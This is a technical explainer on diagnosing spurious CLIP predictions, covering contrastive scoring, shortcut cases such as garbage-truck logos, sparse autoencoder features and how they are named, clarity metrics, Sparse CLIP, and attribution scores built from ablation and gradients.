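# Using sparse autoencoder features to find the cause of spurious CLIP predictions

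## How CLIP makes a prediction, and when that prediction is spurious

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a family of neural networks that score how well an image matches a piece of text. OpenAI released the first models in 2021, and other groups have since trained their own versions on different data. People use CLIP to sort and search images without collecting labelled examples, and use its image encoder to supply visual representations to larger systems. Sometimes a score is high for a bad reason, such as a word printed in the corner of the photograph or the colour of the background. One way to find the reason is to split CLIP's internal representation of an image into thousands of nameable features with a sparse autoencoder (a small auxiliary network), and then estimate how much each feature added to the score. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025)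 combines these steps into a procedure that flags suspicious features automatically.

### From a picture and a text to a score

CLIP has an image encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers (the image embedding), and a text encoder, which turns a text into a list of the same length (the text embedding). Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, drawn largely from English Wikipedia, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query.

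The training task is matching. Each step takes a batch of 32,768 images with their 32,768 texts and adjusts both encoders so that every image embedding points in nearly the same direction as the embedding of its own text, and away from the embeddings of all the other texts in the batch. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors measures the agreement:

$$\text{score}(x, t) = \frac{x \cdot t}{\|x\|\,\|t\|}$$

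Here *x* is the image embedding and *t* is the text embedding. The score lies between −1 and 1 and does not depend on the lengths of the vectors. This task does not specify *which* property of a picture should produce the match. A brand name on the side of a van or the snow behind a dog can help CLIP pick the right text out of 32,768, so the embedding may encode either.

To classify an image, the user writes a text prompt for each class name, and CLIP predicts the class whose prompt scores highest. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes. This matches the original ResNet-50, a conventional network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images, none of which CLIP needed. Using the template "A photo of a …" instead of the bare class name raised accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the text embeddings of 80 such templates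 added another 3.5.

### Prompts and linear classifiers

CLIP can also classify images without its text encoder. The user computes the embeddings of a set of labelled images and trains a linear classifier on them, leaving the image encoder unchanged. The classifier has one weight vector per class, and training fits these vectors so that the correct class's vector has the highest dot product with the image embedding.

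Radford and colleagues point out that prompt scoring is also a linear classifier, with weight vectors that come from language instead of labelled examples. An image contains many visual concepts, and labelled examples don't show which one the label refers to. If every picture of a class has the same kind of background, a weight vector that responds to the background fits the labels as well as one that responds to the object. A prompt avoids this problem by naming the concept directly, but its words can be ambiguous.

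On average, prompts did as well as a linear classifier trained on four labelled images per class. With the full training data, the linear classifier usually did better, by 10 to 25 points on most of the datasets Radford and colleagues tried, which is a strong reason to train one. But on images chosen to be misleading, Dreyer and colleagues found that prompts were less affected by spurious correlations than linear classifiers were, though much more affected by ambiguous words and text inside the picture. Anyone who claims that CLIP relies on a shortcut therefore needs to specify whether it is used with prompts or with a trained classifier, because the same image embedding can support a sound prompt score and a faulty classifier.

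### Inside the image encoder

Radford and colleagues built five image encoders on the older ResNet design and three on the vision transformer. Most work on sparse autoencoders in CLIP concerns the vision transformer.

The encoder cuts the image into non-overlapping square patches. For example, a 224 by 224 pixel image cut into 14 by 14 pixel patches gives 256 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, called a token, that also encodes the patch's position. It then adds one class token, which starts out identical for every image.

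The tokens pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. In the attention part, every token receives a weighted mixture of information from the other tokens. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), is a small network that transforms each token separately. Each part adds its output to a running total called the residual stream.

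After the last layer only the class token counts. An operation called LayerNorm subtracts the average of its entries, divides by their spread and rescales the result, and a matrix then projects it into the space that images share with texts. If *z* is the final state of the class token, the image embedding is

$$x = \text{LayerNorm}(z)\,W$$

where *W* is the projection matrix.

The final class token is the sum of what each part adds, so one can examine each contribution separately. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) wrote the image embedding as a sum over layers, attention heads and patches, which requires some care with LayerNorm. Each term lies in the same space as the text embeddings, so a researcher can compare it directly with a prompt. However, LayerNorm and the cosine both divide by a quantity that depends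 on the whole vector, so removing a term also rescales all the others, and the effect is not just the loss of that term's contribution.

### Spurious, unexpected, or right for the wrong reason

*The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey of the field, describes spurious correlations as links between a label and a non-essential property of the input, such as the background or a secondary object. These links tend to change when the data change. Here, a spurious feature, or shortcut, means a cue that goes with the right answer in the data but is not evidence for it. Backgrounds are a standard example. In Waterbirds, a benchmark built to study spurious correlations, water behind the bird usually goes with the label "waterbird", but a duck in a forest is still a waterbird.

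The word "crane" is a different case. ImageNet has one class for the bird and another for the machine, and the text encoder can't distinguish them from the word alone. Someone looking for birds may be surprised when a building site scores highly, but the machine in the picture is good evidence for one of the prompt's two meanings. The cue is unexpected but not spurious, and the first thing to fix is the prompt. Dreyer and colleagues list such ambiguous words among CLIP's failure cases, which is fair from the point of view of someone who wanted birds. It would still be a mistake to look for a defect in how the image encoder represents cranes.

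A correct answer that rests on a wrong reason is harder to notice than a wrong answer. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary body language. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) documents a case in CLIP. The researchers trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings to distinguish eight ImageNet classes of truck, and it reached 85.0% accuracy, the highest of the models they compared. However, some of the garbage-truck photographs have a textual logo in the lower left corner. When the researchers pasted a similar logo into every test image, accuracy fell to 80.5%, a net loss of 18 images out of 400. More than half of the errors were now other vehicles misclassified as garbage trucks, compared with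 less than 15% for the other models. The accuracy of a conventional supervised network with the same architecture fell only from 83.8% to 83.2%.

The original score of 85.0% did not reveal any of this, because test images normally come from the same source as the training images. The logo appears on garbage trucks in both, so a classifier that detects the logo scores as well as one that detects the truck. Only images that show the logo without a garbage truck, or a garbage truck without the logo, can distinguish the two classifiers.

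Kauffmann and colleagues give a medical example of the same problem. Their classifier detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with 88.6% accuracy, using embeddings from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to radiology images. The X-rays came from two collections. The classifier made no errors on one, which held only negative cases. On the other, its accuracy was 75.2%, and it labeled 40% of the negative cases positive (ten of twenty-five images, so the rate is rough). Finding this gap required knowing which collection each X-ray came from, and very often nobody has that information.

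The truck experiment used a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, not a vision transformer. The damage appeared in a linear classifier trained on photographs in which the logo was correlated with garbage trucks. The experiment did not test whether a logo would also raise the score for the *prompt* "garbage truck", but it does show that the image embedding encodes the logo strongly enough for a classifier to exploit it. Kauffmann and colleagues trace this to CLIP's training, where written words and faces often help to match a picture with its text. On that account, sensitivity to text becomes a shortcut when the task is to recognise trucks, but isn't a flaw in itself.

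### What a heatmap leaves out

The usual tool for finding such cues is a heatmap, which colours each region of an image by its estimated share in the output. Kauffmann and colleagues found the logo with a related method that builds on layer-wise relevance propagation. This technique distributes a network's output backwards one layer at a time, giving each neuron a share in proportion to what it contributed to the next layer, until the shares reach the pixels. To explain why two images have similar embeddings, they did this for every coordinate of both embeddings and multiplied the results, which gave links between regions of one image and regions of the other. For two garbage-truck photographs, strong links connected the logos in CLIP, but connected the trucks in SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two networks trained on images alone.

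This was a success, since nobody had to suspect logos beforehand. But it was an easy case, because the corner of the picture held little else that could have affected the prediction.

Another example from the same study shows that a heatmap can be a poor guide to how much a spurious cue harms accuracy. When CLIP's embeddings were used to classify fish, the heatmaps for pictures of coho salmon concentrated on the face of the person holding the fish. But on images with people in them, reweighted so that the presence of a person no longer gave away the species, CLIP's accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 83.8%. The accuracy of the supervised network, whose heatmaps concentrated on the fish, fell from 86.2% to 84.2%, a drop just 0.7 points smaller than CLIP's.

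A more basic limitation is that a heatmap cannot separate attributes that share the same pixels. If it covers a whole fire engine, it does not show whether the red paint, the outline of the vehicle or the lettering on its side affected the prediction, because it assigns each pixel a single number. Gandelsman and colleagues object that heatmaps do not show the effect of attributes without a location, such as an object's size or shape. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a study of how people use such maps, adds that the highlighting may lead people to give less weight to whatever it leaves out.

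*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes an experiment on networks that could use either the content of an image or a caption written on it. For each network, it was known which of the two mattered more. Human judges tried to work this out from heatmaps and were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For the class "cab", people who saw one network's heatmaps thought the caption mattered more, when the network actually relied more on the image content. The 52% figure doesn't apply to CLIP, because none of these networks was CLIP and the heatmap methods were different. But CLIP heatmaps have the same limitation, because a number per pixel shows which part of the image matters and often doesn't show which property of that part matters.

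### Looking at components instead

A heatmap cannot separate two properties that occupy the same pixels, such as the colour and shape of a red triangle, but those properties may still pass through different components of the network. A component is any internal part that a researcher can examine or remove, such as a neuron or an attention head. In one of the vision transformers that Gandelsman and colleagues studied, the output of one attention head varied mainly along descriptions of colours, and that of another along descriptions of shapes.

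The basic way to test a component is ablation, which means removing its output, running the rest of the network as before, and seeing what changes. The simplest version sets the output to zero. Gandelsman and colleagues used mean-ablation, which replaces the output with its average over many images. This keeps the component's typical output and removes only the part that varies from image to image. Both versions measure whether a component affects a result, rather than whether it is active.

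Kauffmann and colleagues applied the idea to the logo. In an early layer of CLIP, they removed the feature maps (the channels of a convolutional network) that responded most strongly to text. Removing five raised accuracy on the images with pasted logos from 80.5% to 85.0% and left accuracy on the original images practically unchanged at 85.2%. Removing twenty lowered both figures to 81.2%. The logos still didn't reduce accuracy, but the removal had also discarded useful information. It is therefore useful to measure an ablation's effect on ordinary images as well as on the suspicious ones.

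The conclusions an ablation supports also depend on which paths it removes. When Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated the direct contributions of every MLP to the image embedding in the CLIP model ViT-L/14, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Later attention layers still received the MLPs' output and could build on it, so the small drop doesn't show that the MLPs hardly matter.

The researcher still has to choose what to remove. Removing a single neuron can be hard to interpret because, as Dreyer and colleagues note, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that a network represents more properties than it has neurons and spreads each property over many of them. If a neuron responds to both lettering and striped fabric, ablating it may change the score for "garbage truck" without showing which of the two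 was responsible. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find units that each represent a single thing.

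## Splitting an image embedding into sparse features and naming them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is based on the assumption that each image contains only a few of the many things a model can represent. A photograph of a garbage truck may show a truck, a street and some lettering, but not a coral reef or sheet music. If the same holds inside CLIP, a few entries from a very large dictionary should be enough to describe CLIP's internal vector for that photograph. The dictionary can have many more entries than the vector has numbers, because only a few entries are active at a time.

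### The decomposition

Dreyer and colleagues apply the SAE to *z*, the final state of the class token, just before LayerNorm and the projection turn it into the image embedding. The SAE rewrites *z* as a sum:

$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i(z)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(z)$$

The vector $v_i$ is the direction of feature *i* and is the same for every image. The number $a_i(z)$ is the feature's activation in this image, which is zero for nearly all features. Dreyer and colleagues give every direction a length of one, so a feature with an activation of 3 always adds a vector of length 3 to the embedding.

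The bias $b$ is also the same for every image. It roughly represents a typical image, and the features describe how a particular image differs from it. A property that all the training images share can therefore be encoded in $b$ without having its own feature.

The last term, $\varepsilon(z)$, is the error that remains after subtracting the features and the bias from *z*. This term makes the equation true by definition, even for a useless SAE. An SAE's usefulness depends on how small the error is and whether the directions correspond to anything a person would recognise.

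The SAE computes the activations with a small encoder. In the standard form, which Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) set out in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, the encoder subtracts the bias, multiplies by a matrix with one row per feature, and applies a simple non-linear function σ:

$$a = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(z - b)\big)$$

### Training for accuracy and sparsity

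Nobody specifies in advance which features the SAE should contain. Training starts from random values and adjusts the encoder, the directions and the bias to make a loss as small as possible. In the older type of SAE the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|z - \hat{z}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|$$

where $\hat{z}$ is the reconstruction, that is, the features plus the bias. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. On its own it would not be enough, because a dictionary this large can rebuild *z* in countless ways, and most of them are no easier to interpret than the original neurons. The second term, the L1 penalty, puts a price on every unit of activation, so a feature stays active only where it reduces the error by more than it costs. The constant λ sets that price. A drawback is that the penalty depends on the size of the activations as well as their number, so it also shrinks activations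 that ought to be large.

A top-k SAE has no such penalty. It computes all the activations, keeps the *k* largest and sets the others to zero. This leaves the largest activations unchanged and lets the researcher choose the number of active features directly. However, every image gets the same number, whether it shows an empty sky or a crowded market. Compromises include BatchTopK, which applies the limit to a whole batch of images, and JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

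Dreyer and colleagues use a top-k SAE with 30,000 features and *k* = 64, so at most about 0.2% of the dictionary is active for any image. They also modify the reconstruction loss, scaling the original vector *u* and its reconstruction *û* to length one before comparing them:

$$\left\| \frac{u}{\|u\|} - \frac{\hat{u}}{\|\hat{u}\|} \right\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u, \hat{u})$$

The right-hand side depends only on the angle between the two vectors. This makes sense for CLIP because LayerNorm divides out the length of *z*. The loss also includes an average of the same term over the patch tokens, although Dreyer and colleagues later use the SAE only for the class token.

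### What the error term can hide

The error matters for diagnosis because it might contain a shortcut. Suppose the feature for a faint logo has the 65th largest activation. The top-k rule, which keeps 64, sets that activation to zero, and unless other features make up for it, the logo's effect on CLIP's score becomes part of the error. An analysis of the 64 active features would then miss this effect. One partial safeguard is to treat the bias and the error as two extra components and check how much of CLIP's score comes from this unnamed part. Dreyer and colleagues include both components when they derive contribution scores, which estimate each feature's effect on a prediction.

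Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, measured how much such an error reduces classification accuracy. They used a different SAE, from the open-source toolkit Prisma, which takes the class token of a ViT-B/32 CLIP model as input. When they classified images from the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original vectors, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.8% to 67.5%. The drop varied across other datasets. It was 0.5 points on a dataset of cat and dog breeds (89.6% to 89.1%) and 3.8 points on a dataset of flower species (73.3% to 69.5%).

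The Prisma SAE learned its features only from ImageNet, whose classes include over a hundred dog breeds and hardly any flowers. We would expect this pattern if the dictionary has few features for things that are rare in ImageNet. Two datasets aren't enough to confirm this, since flower species may be harder to tell apart after any loss of detail.

The same worry applies to Dreyer and colleagues, who also trained their SAEs on the ImageNet training set. They used 30 rounds, each over a random tenth of the images, equivalent to about three passes through the whole set. The ViT-L/14 model they examine most closely was trained on DataComp-XL, a very large collection of image-text pairs from the web. So the CLIP model may represent many things that the SAE had little opportunity to learn.

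A cue that occurs in only 50 of the 1.28 million training images may get no feature, or share one with something else, because even a perfect feature for it would barely lower the average loss. A feature that separates two similar breeds of terrier would probably lower the loss more. If the SAE finds no trace of a shortcut, the shortcut may be absent from CLIP, or it may have been rare in the SAE's training images. Dreyer and colleagues trained a new SAE on collections of skin images for their work on skin lesions, and diagnosing CLIP in another specialised domain probably also calls for an SAE trained on images from that domain.

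### From a direction to a name

After training, a feature is just a direction with an index number. Dreyer and colleagues name it with a procedure from *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025):

1. Run a large set of images through CLIP and the SAE, and collect those in which the feature has the highest activation.
2. Embed these images with a second model, the labeller, and average the results. The labeller is MobileCLIP-S2, a small CLIP-type model designed to run on phones.
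3. Embed a list of candidate names with the labeller's text encoder. Dreyer and colleagues use the class names of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with many thousands of classes.
4. Compare the average with each name, subtract the score of an empty prompt, and choose the name with the highest result.

The result of the fourth step is the alignment score. If $\bar{m}_j$ is the average embedding of the images for feature *j*, and *t* is the text embedding of a name, then

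$$s_j(t) = \frac{\bar{m}_j \cdot t}{\|\bar{m}_j\|\,\|t\|} - \frac{\bar{m}_j \cdot t_{\text{empty}}}{\|\bar{m}_j\|\,\|t_{\text{empty}}\|}$$

A negative score means the images match an empty prompt better than the name. The subtracted term doesn't depend on *t*, so it can't change which name scores highest for a given feature. It is meant to make scores comparable between features. Some sets of images are close to almost any text, and without the correction their names would all seem to fit well.

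Averaging reduces the influence of details that differ between images, such as backgrounds. On ImageNet, the SemanticLens paper reports that the average stabilizes once it includes about 30 images. The paper's version of the method also crops each image to the region that matters for the component, so unrelated objects have less influence on the name.

The formula does not contain the feature's direction $v_j$, so the name describes the *images* in which the feature is strong, which is not always what the feature responds to. For example, if a feature responds to a logo and most images with this logo are photographs of garbage trucks, the average embedding will be close to "garbage truck" and the feature will get a name that hides the logo. This makes shortcuts harder to find, because they usually appear alongside the correct object. The simplest remedy is to look at the images, including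 those in which the feature is active but the named object is absent.

### What the dictionary contains

Dreyer and colleagues judged a feature's meaning only if it was active in at least 20 images. For ViT-L/14, 17,455 of the 30,000 features met this threshold. The other 12,545 were never or almost never active. Some of these may be used for the patch tokens, which were also part of the training loss.

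To measure how interpretable the usable features are, Dreyer and colleagues use clarity, which is the average similarity between the images that activate a feature most. With *n* images and labeller embeddings $m_1, \dots, m_n$, it is

$$c_j = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} \cos(m_i, m_k)$$

Here *n* is 20. Clarity is high if all the images show fire engines, and low if they show unrelated things such as a fire engine, a wedding and a lizard. When clarity is low, the average embedding may not be close to any of the images, so the name is of little use.

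Most of the 17,455 features had low clarity, which Dreyer and colleagues call unexpected. This is a poor result for the method, but the features with low clarity also tended to activate weakly. Across features, the correlation between clarity and activation in the top 20 images was 0.75. Because a contribution score grows with activation, the features that matter for a prediction are usually among the clearer ones, so someone who examines only the largest contributions will get a better impression of the features than the average suggests. However, Dreyer and colleagues show several features with strong activations and a clarity below 0.4.

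Clarity also rose with the number of images in which a feature was active, although this correlation was weaker. One would expect the opposite if rarer features were more specific and therefore easier to understand.

Dreyer and colleagues then counted the distinct names the features received. The SAE's features received 5,363, compared with fewer than 500 for principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Individual neurons also received far fewer distinct names than the SAE's features. Larger CLIP models yielded more distinct names, with over 20% more for ViT-H/14 than for ViT-B/16.

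The comparison with PCA favours the SAE because the SAE has more directions to name, which has little to do with whether they are meaningful. The SAE has 30,000 features, while PCA and neurons can each provide at most as many directions as the vector has entries. The procedure can name any direction, including a random one, so a larger dictionary will tend to collect more names. An untrained SAE with the same number of features would be a better baseline. In a related test, Klotz and colleagues found that untrained SAEs matched human labels better as their dictionaries grew, simply because there were more features to choose from. The figure of 5,363 shows that the SAE divides images much more finely than PCA does, but not how many of the names are correct.

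### Does high clarity mean that a feature is interpretable?

Clarity is cheap to compute and needs no human judges. Two studies from 2026 give reasons not to rely on it too heavily.

Klotz and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP ViT-L/14 embeddings of two datasets with human annotations. One has bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes, such as wing colour or breast pattern, and the other has everyday scenes with labelled objects. One measure they checked was the MonoSemanticity score, which is similar to clarity but gives more weight to images with stronger activations. They computed it for trained SAEs, an SAE with random weights, and random activations. The score differed little among the three, so a good average doesn't show that an SAE has learned anything. However, the score's inventors meant it for single features, not whole SAEs, and it might still be useful for ranking features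 within one trained SAE.

Klotz and colleagues matched features to human labels and then tested the matches on edited images. An image-editing model changed one attribute of a bird, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one, and kept the rest of the picture the same. A feature that represents spotted breasts should switch on after this edit. The test clearly separated trained SAEs from random ones, which scored near zero.

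Klotz and colleagues also warn against large dictionaries and recommend moderate sizes. For top-k SAEs on the bird images, agreement with the human labels improved until the dictionary reached 2,048 features, but the response to edited images peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Many features in the larger dictionaries apparently coincided with an attribute without representing it. Their largest dictionary had 4,096 features, far fewer than the 30,000 that Dreyer and colleagues used, but they also trained on much smaller datasets, where a large dictionary has less data per feature. It is unclear whether the problem would be better or worse for an SAE trained on all of ImageNet.

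Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared the MonoSemanticity score with a test that uses a language model. From captions of image regions and a feature's activations, the model generates a possible explanation of what the feature represents. It then uses only this explanation and new captions to predict the feature's activations in other images. The explanation is scored by how well these predictions match the real activations.

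The SAEs' MonoSemanticity scores were not correlated with how well their activations were predicted. The SAE with the highest MonoSemanticity score, 0.106, had a correlation of only 0.16 between predicted and real activations. The SAE with the highest correlation, 0.43, had a MonoSemanticity score of 0.001. Reconstruction quality did not help distinguish the SAEs either, since all of them reconstructed their vectors well.

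This evidence is less direct than that of Klotz and colleagues, because the SAEs were trained on image patches from three models other than CLIP. The prediction test is also uncertain. In a survey with 16 participants and two features, the language model's results correlated with people's at 0.62, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87. Poor predictions may also be due to the captions rather than the feature. Still, two measures of "interpretability" that disagree this much can't both measure interpretability in the usual sense. A clarity score can't settle what a feature represents, but a high score is a reason to look at the feature's images first, and a low one is a reason to doubt its name.

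### A labeller that learned from the model under study

Dreyer and colleagues briefly acknowledge that MobileCLIP-S2, their labeller, may itself be affected by spurious correlations and ambiguous language. Its training history makes this concern more serious than they suggest.

Vasu, Pouransari and colleagues (2023), who introduced the labeller in *MobileCLIP*, trained it partly by distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the outputs of larger ones, called teachers. For each batch of images and texts, the teachers produce a table of how well every image matches every text, and training moves the small model's table closer to theirs. The two teachers were OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-XL. *MobileCLIP2* (2025), on the successor models, lists the same pair. The second teacher has the same architecture and training data as the main model that Dreyer and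 colleagues examine, and is very probably the same model. If so, the labeller was trained partly to imitate the model whose mistakes it is meant to help find.

Suppose that a feature responds to construction machinery and raises the score of building sites for a prompt about cranes, the birds. A low alignment score between this feature and the word "crane" would reveal the problem, but the labeller is likely to give photographs of building sites a high score for "crane", for the same reason that CLIP does. The feature will then appear to match the prompt. Similarly, if the labeller places a picture of the written word "pizza" close to the text "pizza", a feature that detects the written word will be named after the food.

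In both examples, the shared fault makes a suspicious feature look normal. This kind of circularity should therefore cause missed shortcuts more often than false alarms, so a list of suspicious features chosen for their low alignment scores probably misses some. This is less of a problem because there are other ways to find such features. Dreyer and colleagues found many cases of ambiguous words and written text with a rule that compares contribution scores between images and doesn't use names, then inspected the results by hand.

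Clarity also depends on the labeller, MobileCLIP-S2. Twenty otherwise unrelated photographs with the same watermark may have high or low clarity, depending on how strongly the model responds to watermarks. Recomputing clarity with an encoder trained only on images would be informative, because it would not have learned from captions that written words matter.

### Concepts without a word in the list

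Even a perfect labeller can only choose from the names it is given, and ImageNet-21k is a list of names for categories of things. Dreyer and colleagues found strongly active features in ViT-L/14 for clip art, computer-game graphics, image captions, watermarks, car logos and the character "O" or "0". None of these had a good match in the list. If the procedure always takes the highest-scoring name, each feature will still be named after some object. SemanticLens therefore leaves a component unnamed when its best score is below a threshold.

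Many typical shortcuts are of this kind. Watermarks and captions, for example, come from how someone produced or published a picture, so a list of object names would not normally include them. A low alignment score with every name is therefore useful, and Dreyer and colleagues use it as a sign that a feature deserves inspection. A longer vocabulary would cover more of these features, but only those that somebody had thought of.

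Some features may not correspond to any text. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs jointly on the image and text embeddings of six models, including two from the original CLIP family. Some features were active for both images and texts, and others for only one. The shared features carried all of the agreement between images and texts, and removing the features specific to either did not hurt performance.

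Image-specific information, such as traces of cropping, is hard for a labeller to name because captions almost never mention it. For the same reason, it should have little effect on which prompt gets the highest score. But it is still present in the image embedding, and a linear classifier trained on labelled images could use it. The features that are hardest to name may therefore be a bigger danger for trained classifiers than for classification with prompts. This is an inference from the geometry, and Dhimoïla and colleagues did not test it on shortcuts.

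### Building the sparse features into CLIP

An SAE approximates the embeddings of a model that is already trained, so it leaves an error term, and it has no text encoder, so its features need an outside labeller. Qin and colleagues avoid both the error term and the labeller by training a version of CLIP that is sparse from the start. Their Sparse CLIP has a final projection 72 times wider than ordinary CLIP's, which gives embeddings with 55,296 entries, and a ReLU function sets every negative entry to zero. The training task stays the same, with no decoder or reconstruction loss.

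Each entry of the embedding now acts as a feature, and images and texts share the same features. The score then splits into one term per feature, with nothing left over:

$$\text{score}(x, t) = \sum_i \frac{x_i\,t_i}{\|x\|\,\|t\|}$$

A feature adds to the score only if it is active in both the image and the prompt. (As in ordinary CLIP, removing one still rescales the others.)

Qin and colleagues trained two sparse models, Sparse and Sparse+, and an ordinary one on 2.2 billion image-text pairs. Sparse+ uses a training setting that leaves fewer features active than in Sparse.

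| Model (ViT-L/14) | Active entries | ImageNet accuracy | Average of six ImageNet-type tests | Finding the image for a caption | Finding the caption for an image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100% | 78.0% | 75.1% | 45.5% | 62.7% |
| Sparse | 0.66% | 77.1% | 75.6% | 43.7% | 59.9% |
| Sparse+ | 0.47% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 41.8% | 57.0% |

The sparse models classify images about as well as the ordinary one, with under 1% of their entries active. They are worse at retrieval, which means finding the right image for a caption or the right caption for an image. Qin and colleagues suggest this is because the sparse models mainly capture the main subject of a picture, whereas the captions in this test usually mention several. If so, this is a disadvantage for studying shortcuts, which are often in the background.

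Sparse+ also improved clarity, scoring 0.559 on ImageNet, compared with 0.519 and 0.521 for two publicly available SAEs. The whole-dataset baseline was 0.485, so these differences are larger than they look, although the doubts about such scores apply here too. These figures are not comparable with those of Dreyer and colleagues because they come from a different encoder and include every image that activates a feature. Sparse+ also had 344 active features in an average ImageNet picture, over five times the 64 that Dreyer and colleagues allow, which leaves more to read through for each prediction.

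Naming is simpler because the text encoder uses the same features. Qin and colleagues ran 98,619 English words through the encoder and recorded which words activated each feature most. For most features, these words matched the images. This method needs no outside labeller, but the names come from the model under study, so an ambiguous word can still be misleading.

In one example from Qin and colleagues, the features for "dog" and "cat" are active for realistic photographs, abstract logos and the written words. They present this as evidence of robust visual understanding, and for many purposes it is. But someone who wants to know whether CLIP recognised a dog or read the word "dog" would need two separate features. Training that rewards agreement between images and texts does little to separate them, and an SAE trained only on images may do better.

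Sparse CLIP also has practical drawbacks. The wider projection adds 14% to the number of parameters in the image encoder, and Qin and colleagues leave open whether the good accuracy is due to these extra parameters or to sparsity. A factor of 72 was the largest that fit in the memory of an 80-gigabyte graphics card. Most importantly, researchers have to train Sparse CLIP from scratch, and what they learn from its features does not transfer directly to existing CLIP models. To explain a score from a model already in use, they still need an SAE or some other decomposition of that model.

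## Measuring how much each feature contributed to a prediction

A feature can be strongly active in an image and still have no effect on the score for a particular prompt. In a photograph of a garbage truck with lettering on its side, a lettering feature will probably be active, but this doesn't show that the lettering raised the score for "garbage truck". A diagnosis needs a number that measures how much one feature affected the score for one image and one prompt.

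### Setting one feature to zero

The most direct way to get this number is to remove the feature and score the image again. The SAE writes the final class token *z* as a sum of features, a bias and an error, so removing feature *j* means subtracting its term, $a_j v_j$, and leaving everything else in place. The feature's contribution is the resulting loss in score:

$$\Delta_j = \text{score}(x, t) - \text{score}(x_{a_j = 0},\, t)$$

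A positive value means the feature raised the score, and a negative value means the image would have matched the prompt better without it.

Zero is a sensible replacement value for an SAE feature, because most features have an activation of zero in most images. The SAE does not run again after a feature is set to zero, so the feature with the 65th largest activation doesn't become active in its place, and the error term doesn't change.

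### Replacing the removal with a gradient

Researchers who study language models use a similar test called activation patching. They run a model on two inputs that differ in one detail, copy a component's activation from one run into the other, and measure how much the output changes. Each component requires a separate run, so testing thousands of them takes a lot of compute.

*Attribution Patching* (Nanda, 2023) introduced a faster approximation. It treats the output as a locally linear function of the activations, so it estimates the effect of a patch by multiplying the change in the activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that activation. A single backward pass computes the gradient for every component. According to Nanda, the method needs two forward passes and one backward pass in total, however many components there are.

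Dreyer and colleagues adapt this to CLIP by using zero as the replacement value, which makes the second input unnecessary. The contribution score of feature *j* is then its activation times its gradient:

$$R_j = a_j\,\frac{\partial\, \text{score}(x,t)}{\partial a_j} \approx \Delta_j$$

Both a feature's activation and its gradient matter when measuring its contribution. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) ranked the SAE features of image patches by their effect on a feature of the class token. One feature came second when the ranking used activation and gradient together, but 146th when it used the gradient alone. Small changes in this feature had little effect, but its activation was very large. *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers* (Sula, 2026) used the same combination to correct heatmaps, which made them more faithful on three measures. One of the two models was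 a CLIP ViT-B/32.

The gradient saves little time in the setting that Dreyer and colleagues study most closely. They analyse the class token after the last transformer block, where only LayerNorm, the projection and the cosine remain. At most 64 features are active, so computing every exact loss means repeating these three fast steps up to 64 times, while the transformer blocks, which take most of the compute, run only once. The approximation saves more time in earlier layers, where each removal requires running all the later layers again.

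### The three parts of a contribution score

After the last block, the gradient has a form that is simple enough to interpret. As well as centring *z* and dividing by its spread, LayerNorm adds a fixed bias, which Dreyer and colleagues assume is small enough to ignore. Dividing by the spread then changes only the length of the embedding, which has no effect on the cosine, and all the other steps are linear. The image embedding therefore points in the same direction as a sum with one vector per component:

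$$X = \sum_i a_i\, q_i$$

Here $q_i$ is what the feature direction $v_i$ becomes after the linear steps. The SAE's bias and error count as two extra components with an activation of 1. Writing *y* for the score, we have

$$y = \frac{X \cdot t}{\|X\|\,\|t\|}$$

A small increase in $a_j$ changes the dot product on top, but also the length of *X* below. The quotient rule combines the two effects:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j} = \frac{q_j \cdot t}{\|X\|\,\|t\|} - y\,\frac{q_j \cdot X}{\|X\|^2}$$

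Multiplying by $a_j$ and collecting the lengths gives

$$R_j = a_j\,\frac{\|q_j\|}{\|X\|}\,\Big(\cos(q_j, t) - y\,\cos(q_j, X)\Big)$$

Dreyer and colleagues write the same result with LayerNorm left visible:

$$R_j = a_j\,\frac{\|p_j\|}{\|x\|}\,\frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|\tilde z\|}\,\Big(\text{LogitLens}_j(t) - y\,\cos(p_j, x)\Big)$$

In their version, $p_j$ is the feature direction after LayerNorm and the projection, and a tilde means subtracting the average of a vector's entries from each entry. The two fractions multiply to $\|q_j\|/\|X\|$, so the formulas agree.

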